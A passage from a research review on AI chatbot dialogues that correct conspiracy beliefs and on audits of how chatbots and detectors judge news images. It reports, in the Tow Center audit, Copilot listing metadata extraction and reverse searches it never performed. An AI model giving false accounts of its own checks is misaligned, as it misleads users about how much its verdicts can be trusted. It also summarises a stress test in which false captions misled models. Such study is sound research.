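Researchers would then need to test people without the chatbot, immediately and again some weeks later, using new images in a counterbalanced order. The test should include real photographs with true captions, real photographs with false captions, and AI-generated images. One version should allow web searches and another should not, so that people who have learned to check sources can use that skill. Researchers should also record accuracy during the conversations, since a chatbot that teaches well may correct fewer mistakes while teaching.

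Such an experiment would not need a very large sample if the test were long enough. Suppose people judge about 72% of items correctly, and true skill varies between them with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 350 people per group with a four-item test, but only about 90 with a 20-item test. They would have to recruit more to allow for people who miss the later session.

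## Randomised experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have the large samples, control groups and follow-up sessions that most research on news images lacks. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group without AI in either of their experiments and published no result on retention. Jaidka and colleagues had a control group and a second session a week later, but their chatbot mainly asked questions instead of arguing for an answer. Text-only experiments therefore provide the best evidence on whether persuasive dialogues cause corrections, which parts of the dialogues matter and how long the corrections last.

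### The original experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it at least 50.

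They then randomly assigned people to discuss either their theory or an unrelated topic with GPT-4 Turbo. For the debunking conversation, they gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, participants rated the statement again.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. The debunking conversation lowered it by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect was only about six points among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Most people became less sure without rejecting the theory. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

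GPT-4 Turbo could not search the web, so it might have persuaded people with invented facts. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who examined 128 of its claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

### How long corrected beliefs last

Costello and colleagues recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months. Belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change by the two-month session was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.2 to +2.3.

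About 16% of participants missed the ten-day session and 32% missed the two-month one, in almost equal shares from both groups. Dropout on this scale could not have produced the result, because even if everyone who missed the two-month session had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 16.8 points among the rest would still average about 11 points overall.

Later experiments found that the effect faded more. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a conversation about working from home. Five to six weeks later, 896 participants returned, and a persistence analysis suggested that 49% of the immediate change remained.

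That figure makes the correction look less durable than it was. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen only to 70.3 by the later session, so about 80% of the drop remained. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the apparent decay to the control group, whose belief also fell over the month through regression to the mean, narrowing the gap between the groups.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, found a similar pattern with 375 people who held misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. After the conversations, belief was 36.6 points lower among participants who had discussed their strongest misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than among those who had had a neutral conversation. The gap shrank to 29.1 points after ten days and 20.0 after two months. Over that time, the corrected group's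 belief rose by only about five points, while the neutral group's fell by ten.

Political opinions seem to revert more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained after a month. But these conversations aimed to change attitudes, and a person can accept every fact in an argument about policy and still return to their old position.

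Corrections to factual beliefs can last for weeks. How much of the effect seems to last depends partly on whether researchers compare people's ratings with their own earlier ratings or with those of a control group whose ratings are also changing.

### Removing parts of the conversation

The original experiments showed that the conversations worked, but not why. The model supplied facts, but it was also polite, fluent and long-winded, and people may have thought it was neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed or changed such features one at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants in total. The first, which used GPT-4, had 1,290.

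| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard version, adjusted for initial belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | |
| No facts or arguments | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
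| Persuasive aim disclosed | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. In that version, GPT-4 still told people their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

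The instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and reasoning, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Analysis of the transcripts found that belief fell further when GPT-4's first message relied more on evidence or credible sources, while rapport and storytelling had no detectable association with the size of the fall. These correlations may not be causal, because GPT-4 may have found better evidence against theories that were easier to give up anyway.

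The version with shorter replies matters for practical use because few people want to read long replies about a picture in their feed. It cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of factual claims by about a third. As far as the experiment could tell, it reduced belief at least as much as the standard version.

However, the experiment could not reliably detect small differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect. If presenting the conversation as a debate made it three points less effective, the researchers had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting this. They also removed features separately, so several small losses could add up in a chatbot that was blunt, brief and openly persuasive all at once. The results show that none of these features is essential for a large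 effect, but some may still help.

### Does the correction need to be a conversation?

The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, tested whether people need to be able to reply. It compared the standard conversation to a single tailored message and to a control conversation.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the control conversation. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The exchange of replies may therefore account for about a fifth of the effect, but the share could be close to zero or as much as two fifths. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about a third of the conversation's effect.

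More people abandoned the conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%), which may make the conversation look more effective than it was. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed their beliefs, the conversation's effect relative to the control group was 12.5 points and the message's was 10.3, about 82% as large.

Several other experiments compared having a conversation with reading a text. The shares in the next table come from dividing one published effect by another, except for the 79%, which the researchers estimated themselves.

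| Experiment | What people read instead | Share of the conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | One message answering their reasons | 79% |
| Corbett and Tangen, psychology misconceptions | A textbook-style passage on the misconception | 73% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, political issues | A 200-word persuasive message | 66% to 71% |
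| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | A statement that the belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory | 29% |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump and Kirk shootings | A list of 15 facts about the event | 13% to 19% |

Texts that argued against a person's particular belief had about two thirds or more of the effect of a conversation. A bare statement that the belief was wrong had much less effect, as did a general list of facts, which might never mention the detail that had made the person suspicious. These rankings are rough because the topics, models and participants all differed, but they suggest that addressing the right claim contributes more to a correction than letting people reply.

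A conversation may have no advantage over a single message when people have little to object to. In the randomised trial *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a chatbot and a single AI-written message both made people more willing to be screened for bowel cancer, with no detectable difference between the two for either colonoscopy or stool tests.

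A conversation's advantage might also fade sooner than the correction itself. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, the conversation group was ahead of the textbook group by 9.8 points immediately afterwards, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. The last difference was no longer significant (p ≈ .10), and Corbett and Tangen conclude that the groups had converged. Their figures are weak evidence for this, because the last difference was nearly as large as the first. The advantage may have shrunk a little over the two months or not at all.

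### Beliefs about breaking news

Most well-known conspiracy theories are old, and a model's training data contains decades of evidence against them. News images often concern events from the past few days, which are absent from the training data and about which reporters and investigators have established little. Conversations about news images are therefore more like the experiments that Costello and colleagues ran after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk than like conversations about the Moon landing.

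The researchers surveyed people three to eleven days after the attempt on Trump's life and six to eight days after Kirk's killing. They analysed 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the first event and 1,042 with such beliefs about the second. Participants discussed the attempt on Trump's life with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, or Kirk's killing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for at least five rounds.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, the conversations lowered belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. They also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of 15 facts did, although dropout leaves some doubt about this advantage in the Trump experiment. The effects are about half as large as those in the original experiments, which could be due to a shortage of evidence or to the different models and participants.

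After the attempt on Trump's life, when there was little evidence and nobody knew the gunman's motive, Gemini spent less of its text on facts and reasoning than it did with older theories, and more on urging caution, asking open questions and recommending reliable sources. It persuaded some people that their theory was unproven, but it did not detectably increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained very little. After Kirk's killing, when more was known about the suspect, Gemini relied on facts about as much as it did with older theories, and trust in the official explanation rose by about five points.

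Unlike ordinary chatbot users, the researchers also gave Gemini a summary they had written from the news coverage, which separated confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions. This summary was Gemini's only source on the attempt on Trump's life. For Kirk's murder it could also search the web, but in 34 conversations it still told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and leaving them out hardly changed the immediate results.

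#### Effects on other beliefs

Some of these experiments also measured whether a conversation about one theory weakened belief in others. In the first of the original experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants about 15 widespread conspiracy theories. After a debunking conversation, average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points, and two months later it was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

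The evidence is mixed on whether debunking conversations about breaking news also reduce other conspiracy beliefs. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had had a debunking conversation about the first gunman were less likely to say that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second (odds ratio 0.52). If half the control group believed this, that ratio would mean about a third of the debunking group did. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, and their effect on general conspiracy beliefs was small and not robust.

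Corbett and Tangen found no effect on misconceptions that people had not discussed. Whether the effect spreads may depend on how beliefs are connected. Many conspiracy theories depend on the idea that powerful people hide the truth, so an argument against one can weaken belief in another. Misconceptions about memory and lie detection have no such link, and neither do judgements about two unrelated news images.

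Even in the conspiracy experiments, these changes do not count as transfer if transfer means better judgement. All 15 theories were false, so a person could score better just by becoming more doubtful of everything.

### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

People might accept a correction from a chatbot because they think machines are impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert. All of them talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. Neither drop differed detectably between the two groups.

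Not everyone in the "expert" group believed the label. When they later described their partner, 45% wrote in terms that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues got the same result when they left out the people who suspected an AI. They conclude that a human expert with the same facts would probably be just as persuasive.

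In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had them discuss a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Relative to a control conversation, belief in the theory fell by 7.9 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral than the AI.

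Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, where people have more at stake than in a theory about the Kennedy assassination, and that attitudes to AI may have become more negative. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those with the human label. The people who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the excluded people had responded only as much as those with the AI label, the difference between the labels would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4.

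Neither experiment suggests that corrections depend on people's respect for machines, though trust does seem to help. In data that Costello and colleagues pooled from three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about two points larger. People with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group did. The source may matter more when the topic is political, as it is for many disputed news images. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they see a model as politically biased.

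### What carries over to news images

People in these experiments' control groups, who discussed an unrelated topic, hardly changed their ratings. This supports the view that conversations caused most of the improvement on news images in the experiments by Rani and colleagues, although people may reconsider a guess about a picture more readily than a conspiracy theory they have believed for years.

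#### How much evidence there is

The size of the effect seems to depend partly on how much evidence the model can use. Compared with control conversations, belief fell by about 37 points for misconceptions about psychology, 12 to 17 for established conspiracy theories and 7 for breaking news. This ranking is only suggestive because the experiments differed in many other ways. Boissin and colleagues also found a smaller effect for pseudoscience than for conspiracy theories, although there is plenty of evidence against both.

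News images vary in the same way. A model with web search may be able to show that an old photograph has a false caption if the original is still in a newspaper's archive. If an AI-generated picture of a street clash appeared an hour ago, the only evidence the model finds against it may be a suspicious shadow and the lack of news reports, and a real clash might not have been reported yet either.

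When little evidence was available, Gemini urged caution, which worked partly because the experiment asked only about conspiracy theories. Telling people to wait for reliable sources should lower belief in almost any dramatic claim. If half the images in a set of news images were genuine, the same advice would make people doubt those too. The seven-point fall after breaking news therefore shows that a model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories when there is little evidence, but not that it can help people tell real images from fabricated ones.

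#### Evidence that people can see

Most participants in the text experiments could not check a claim about the temperature of burning steel, but anyone can count the fingers on a hand in a picture. That could make a correction more convincing, and it might let people notice when the model is wrong. But a picture can also make a false claim harder to correct. In research that Jaidka and colleagues review, people found false claims more credible with an image than in text alone, and a written rebuttal reduced this difference but did not remove it.

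#### Guesses and convictions

Participants in the text experiments had usually held their beliefs for some time, and in *Just the Facts* they rated them at about 81 out of 100 on average before the conversation. But participants in the image experiments had just seen the item for the first time. In the three conversations that Rani and colleagues print, people began with only 50% or 60% confidence in their answer.

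This probably explains why judgements of images changed so much more often, since people who are guessing have little reason to resist correction. Participants in the month-long experiment corrected 81% of their mistakes, whereas 23% of believers in the GPT-5.2 experiment moved to the other side of the scale.

A conversation may also be less necessary for such guesses. Rabb and colleagues found that calling a belief a dangerous conspiracy theory lowered it by less than four points out of 100, but a plain "false" label roughly halved belief in the fabricated headlines that Guo and colleagues tested. Jaidka and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of Sniffer, a system that detects false captions on real photographs. After reading Sniffer's explanation, people reclassified 87% of the items they had wrongly accepted. The evaluation used different people and pictures from the month-long experiment,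 so the 87% is not directly comparable with that experiment's percentage. Still, a short written explanation might correct most mistakes about images, leaving little for a conversation to add.

Retention is harder to predict. At the follow-up sessions, participants in the original conspiracy experiment reread a statement of their own theory, on a subject they had often thought about. Someone who misjudged a picture may forget both the picture and the correction within a month, but they also have no long-standing belief to return to. The text experiments show that a conversation can produce a lasting correction, but they do not provide an estimate for news images.

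When the model gave no evidence, belief in conspiracy theories fell only about a third as much as in the full conversation. Researchers could run the same comparison with images, with one group discussing each image with a model that gives the correct answer but no evidence, and another having the full conversation. If accuracy rose almost as much without evidence, participants in the image experiments had probably been accepting the model's answer more than weighing its reasons.

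## How often chatbots judge news images correctly

Chatbots misjudge some of the pictures people ask them about every day, unlike the screened items in the month-long experiment. In audits from 2025 and 2026, chatbots judged fabricated pictures to be authentic and called some genuine press photographs AI-generated. The auditors mostly chose difficult items, so their results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

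### Three ways to reach a verdict

To judge a picture, a chatbot can examine it for visible flaws, search the web, or check the file for a watermark or a record of its origin.

AI-generated images now have fewer visible flaws. In September 2026, an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course spread on social media. In *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak (2026) reports that Claude leaned towards calling it real, citing consistent shadows and anatomically correct hands. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave similar answers. Claude may have described the picture accurately, but a good image generator gets both of these right too.

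Most of the chatbots in a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism seemed to search for a picture by describing it in words and looking up those words, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. A reverse image search, such as Google's or TinEye's, instead turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches. Many pictures can fit the same description, so searching by description can find the wrong one. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because both pictures show a partially collapsed kitchen ceiling.

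An image file may carry two kinds of signal. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks the pixels with an invisible watermark that software can detect. Content Credentials are a signed record of the file's origin and editing history, stored as metadata. A screenshot can remove the metadata, and heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable, as OpenAI explains. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns that people have also built tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks. Many generators may add no signal that a given checking tool recognises.

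Flaws and watermarks help establish whether AI made or altered a picture, but not where or when a genuine photograph was taken. Finding that out usually requires a search, although Content Credentials can help if they record when a camera took the picture and the record has survived.

### Genuine press photographs

The Tow Center tested seven models: OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It gave each model ten photographs of news events by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did so just over a quarter of the time. If the Tow Center divided its queries evenly, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers.

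The standard was stricter than most readers need, because they can usually judge a caption without knowing the photographer's name. The models did best on location, then date, then photographer. An early mistake often made the rest of the answer wrong. For example, Grok gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" shirt in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia and concluded that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy.

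The models' answers on whether the photographs were real are closer to the judgements in the news-image experiments. Every model called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high called six AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough reverse search had found no copy in reputable outlets. Some answers changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot of a photograph instead of a downloaded copy.

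Because all ten photographs were real, a model that answered "real" to everything would have had a perfect score on this question.

A chatbot may also list checks it never made. Copilot claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that contained none, run several reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

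### Fabricated pictures and videos

Chatbots can fail to recognise pictures made with their own company's image generator. *AI's blind spot*, an AFP report from November 2025 (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), describes a fabricated picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. A web developer had made it with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, but AI Mode, a chatbot in Google's search engine, said it was authentic. In another case, both Gemini and Copilot said a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir was authentic, although somebody had made it with Gemini.

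The picture of Co probably carried a SynthID watermark, but AI Mode may not have been able to check for it. Google only announced in May 2026, in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, that it was extending these checks to Search, including AI Mode. AI Mode might answer the same question better now.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, ran a larger test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos that promoted false claims and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. They name the chatbots but not the model versions.

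| Chatbot | Failed to identify the video as AI-generated, logo removed | Failed to identify it, logo visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 answers (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

The chatbots seem to have relied heavily on the logo, since they usually cited it when they identified a video correctly. Grok saw the logo on one video but attributed the clip to "Sora News", which does not exist. Search may have made some answers worse. When asked about an unmarked video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

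These failure rates include refusals to answer, which leave the user uninformed but are less harmful than false assurances. Each chatbot's 40 answers concern only 20 videos, all fabricated, so the test does not measure how often the chatbots would reject genuine footage. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, yet ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. Gemini did better with pictures from Google's own Nano Banana Pro, recognising all five after NewsGuard removed their visible watermarks, presumably because the invisible ones remained.

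### Full Fact's trial and the companies' replies

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims that its reporters were about to debunk. The reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. They asked again after publishing each fact-check. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards.

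Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or videos. In 14 of these, at least one model called a fabricated or edited item real, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. In ten, models linked genuine material to the wrong event, place or date. For example, ChatGPT and Grok both said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. In two more, ChatGPT mistook scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series for real footage. In the last, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire AI-generated. Full Fact mostly asked about false claims, which gave the models few chances to reject something genuine, so this single error doesn't show that such errors are rare.

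Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel that few people use. This is a fair point about Gemini 2.5, but leaving out both 2.5 models would remove only three of the 33 entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the newest generation in the trial, appears in seven. Google also reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them, but Full Fact's articles were online by then. Full Fact had seen several models correct themselves after such articles appeared, so the retest does not show how Gemini would have handled the claims when they were new.

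OpenAI also pointed out that developer access differs from the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is important because a model that cannot open a link has to guess from the question, so its answer is little evidence of its ability to judge pictures. This might explain why ChatGPT described an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. But people also paste links into chatbots, and a chatbot that cannot see the picture should tell them so. X did not respond to questions about Grok, which made errors in 23 of the 33 entries.

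The trial is therefore good evidence that these models gave false answers to reasonable questions about breaking news, but weaker evidence of how well they judge an uploaded picture or how the consumer apps would have performed.

### Dedicated detectors also make mistakes

A chatbot could pass the picture to a specialised detector, which estimates the likelihood that AI made it. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report testing five such tools for NewsGuard in April and May 2026. They used 15 authentic photographs related to the war with Iran and two AI-edited versions of each: a light edit that improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background, and a heavy edit that changed the picture's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

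| Detector | Authentic photographs called AI-generated | Light edits called AI-generated | Heavy edits called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 (NewsGuard's figures conflict) |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The tools called authentic photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks (13.33%), with rates for individual tools ranging from 0% to 40%. The two tools with no false alarms also missed more heavy edits than the others, perhaps because they require stronger evidence before they call a picture AI-generated. AI or Not did well on both measures, but the ranking is uncertain because each tool was tested on only 15 authentic photographs. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of authentic photographs would still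 have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 15.

For the light edits, it is unclear which answer is right, because an AI tool had altered the picture but the event in it was real. This ambiguity can mislead people. When Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some users cited that result as proof he had been killed. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

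### When text outweighs the picture

Chatbots usually receive a picture with a caption, a question or search results, and this text can change how they interpret the picture. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested six models on 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. They asked a question about each picture and added a false sentence that supported the answer common sense would suggest. For a picture of a penguin in a desert, for instance, the sentence might describe a camel.

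GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with the picture and question alone, and only 7.9% with the false sentence, although its instructions gave priority to the picture. The researchers then split the task into two requests. GPT-5.1 first described the picture without seeing the sentence, then weighed that description against the sentence, and its score rose to 84.2%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model being tested and on which model wrote the false sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6% without added text and 52.3% with the false sentences, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash had written. On 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% despite new false sentences written by GPT-4o.

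GPT-5.1's results with true sentences are also strange. Its score fell to 17.8% with Gemini's true sentences but was 93.0% with GPT-4o's on the smaller set. A model that simply followed the text should do well when the text is true, so something about Gemini's sentences probably contributed to the low scores. Lai and Huang describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is. The benchmark also measures whether models can report what a picture shows, which is only part of judging its authenticity.

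The finding still matters for persuasive dialogues about news images. Rani and colleagues gave GPT-4o the headline, search results and picture together. This helped the model in their pre-test, but it might also let a false headline influence how the model interprets the picture. Having the model describe the picture first could reduce this risk. In Lai and Huang's main test, the two-step procedure did better than the single request for five of the six models.

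### Why the audits do not give an average error rate

Full Fact reports how many errors it found but not how many questions it asked. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers from individual models. If Full Fact had asked all five models about 100 claims, that would be 60 errors in 500 answers, or 12%. With 300 claims it would be 4%.

The choice of items also affects the measured error rate. Fact-checkers investigate claims that are already misleading people, and NewsGuard chose videos that promoted known falsehoods. If a chatbot got 60% of such hard cases wrong but 5% of ordinary pictures, its overall error rate would be 10.5% if hard cases made up a tenth of the questions and 32.5% if they made up half. The error rate in an audit of only hard cases would be 60%.

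GPT-4o correctly judged 89% of 55 randomly drawn MiRAGeNews items. That figure is closer to an average, but only for that collection and when the model is given search results. To estimate how often chatbots mislead the public, researchers would need a random sample of the pictures people ask chatbots about, such as those in requests to Grok and Perplexity on social media.

### How things stood in late 2026

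Full Fact's trial, the most recent of these systematic tests, did not cover models released in the second half of 2026, and there does not yet seem to be a comparable audit of them. Journalists have reported individual cases, usually without naming the model version.

*If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) investigated a fabricated picture of Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at a White House dinner on 24 September. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (International Business Times UK, 2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said there was not enough evidence. Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had leaned towards the wrong answer on the picture of Trump and Harp. Two pictures are too few to show which chatbot is best, but they show that widely used chatbots were still making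 such mistakes in September 2026 and that a second chatbot may contradict the first.

Watermark checks have improved more clearly. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images alongside Content Credentials and opened a public page for checking them (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). In October, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the companies whose watermarks the detector covers, with Apple to follow.

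Asking a chatbot can give a different result from using that website. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app recognises SynthID watermarks only from Google's own tools, though it can also read Content Credentials from other companies. A screenshot of a picture made with ChatGPT does not keep the Content Credentials. The SynthID Detector may still find OpenAI's watermark in the screenshot, but Gemini would have to rely on flaws in the image and on search.

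A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a SynthID watermark can come from an edit, as with the privacy blurring in the genuine photograph of Ro Khanna. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, nevertheless writes that the watermark almost guarantees that AI generated the file. OpenAI's help page is more careful, explaining that a signal shows that an OpenAI tool processed the file but not how much the tool changed it.

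A negative result proves even less. Google's help page says a missing watermark means Google's AI did not make or edit the picture, but it also says repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable. Gemini was more cautious about the picture of Trump and Harp. It found no SynthID watermark but said the picture might still be AI-generated.

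## What happens to belief when the model is wrong

Both news-image experiments by Rani and colleagues used items that GPT-4o had judged correctly, so they can't show how people respond to a chatbot that argues for the wrong answer. In experiments with political headlines, fact-checked claims and conspiracy theories, people moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though often less readily than when it was right.

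### Trust in headlines follows the verdict

In a study by He and colleagues, 705 Americans used a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 to check political headlines less than six months old, each shown with an image from the article. Participants first rated how much they trusted eight headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline before rating that headline again. The chatbot searched the web, opened with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable), and cited news articles and, where possible, a professional fact-check.

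One version leaned left and the other leaned right. In the first experiment, 412 people used both, and in the second, 293 people chose one. Between 80% and 91% of verdicts were correct, depending on the version and the type of headline.

| Verdict | Headline | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Correct | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
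| Wrong | True | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Wrong | False | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | True | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| Unverifiable | False | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A verdict of "false" lowered trust by about a point whether or not it was correct, but a verdict of "true" raised trust in false headlines only a quarter to a half as much as in true ones. Participants may have noticed something wrong with the chatbot's case, or they may already have trusted the false headlines, leaving less room for trust to rise.

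The researchers did not assign the errors at random. GPT-5.1 made them on headlines that were hard for it to judge, which may be ambiguous or exaggerated in ways that also make people's trust less stable. The published significance tests imply that only about 400 of some 5,600 ratings followed a wrong verdict. Because about 43 people rated each headline and the chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline, those 400 ratings may concern only ten or twenty of the 132 headlines.

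Differences between headlines are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Within minutes, trust in true headlines rose by about a point after a correct verdict and fell by about a point after a wrong one. The main results also held in a separate analysis that accounted for differences between headlines.

#### The small role of political match

People might be expected to dismiss a chatbot from the other political side. Participants were not told that the chatbots had a political leaning, but most recognised the difference. They saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. When they could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

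Matching the chatbot's politics to the participant's made little difference to its influence. In the first experiment, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, an effect He and colleagues call negligible. The match mattered somewhat more for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For false headlines, they found no effect. Both versions of the chatbot had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where they could, which may have made them seem less partisan than a chatbot that relied only on one side's outlets.

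### The earlier experiment with ChatGPT

Three years earlier, ChatGPT's fact-checks had failed to help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people 40 political headlines with images and asked either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment below every headline, others could open it if they wanted, and a control group saw only the headlines.

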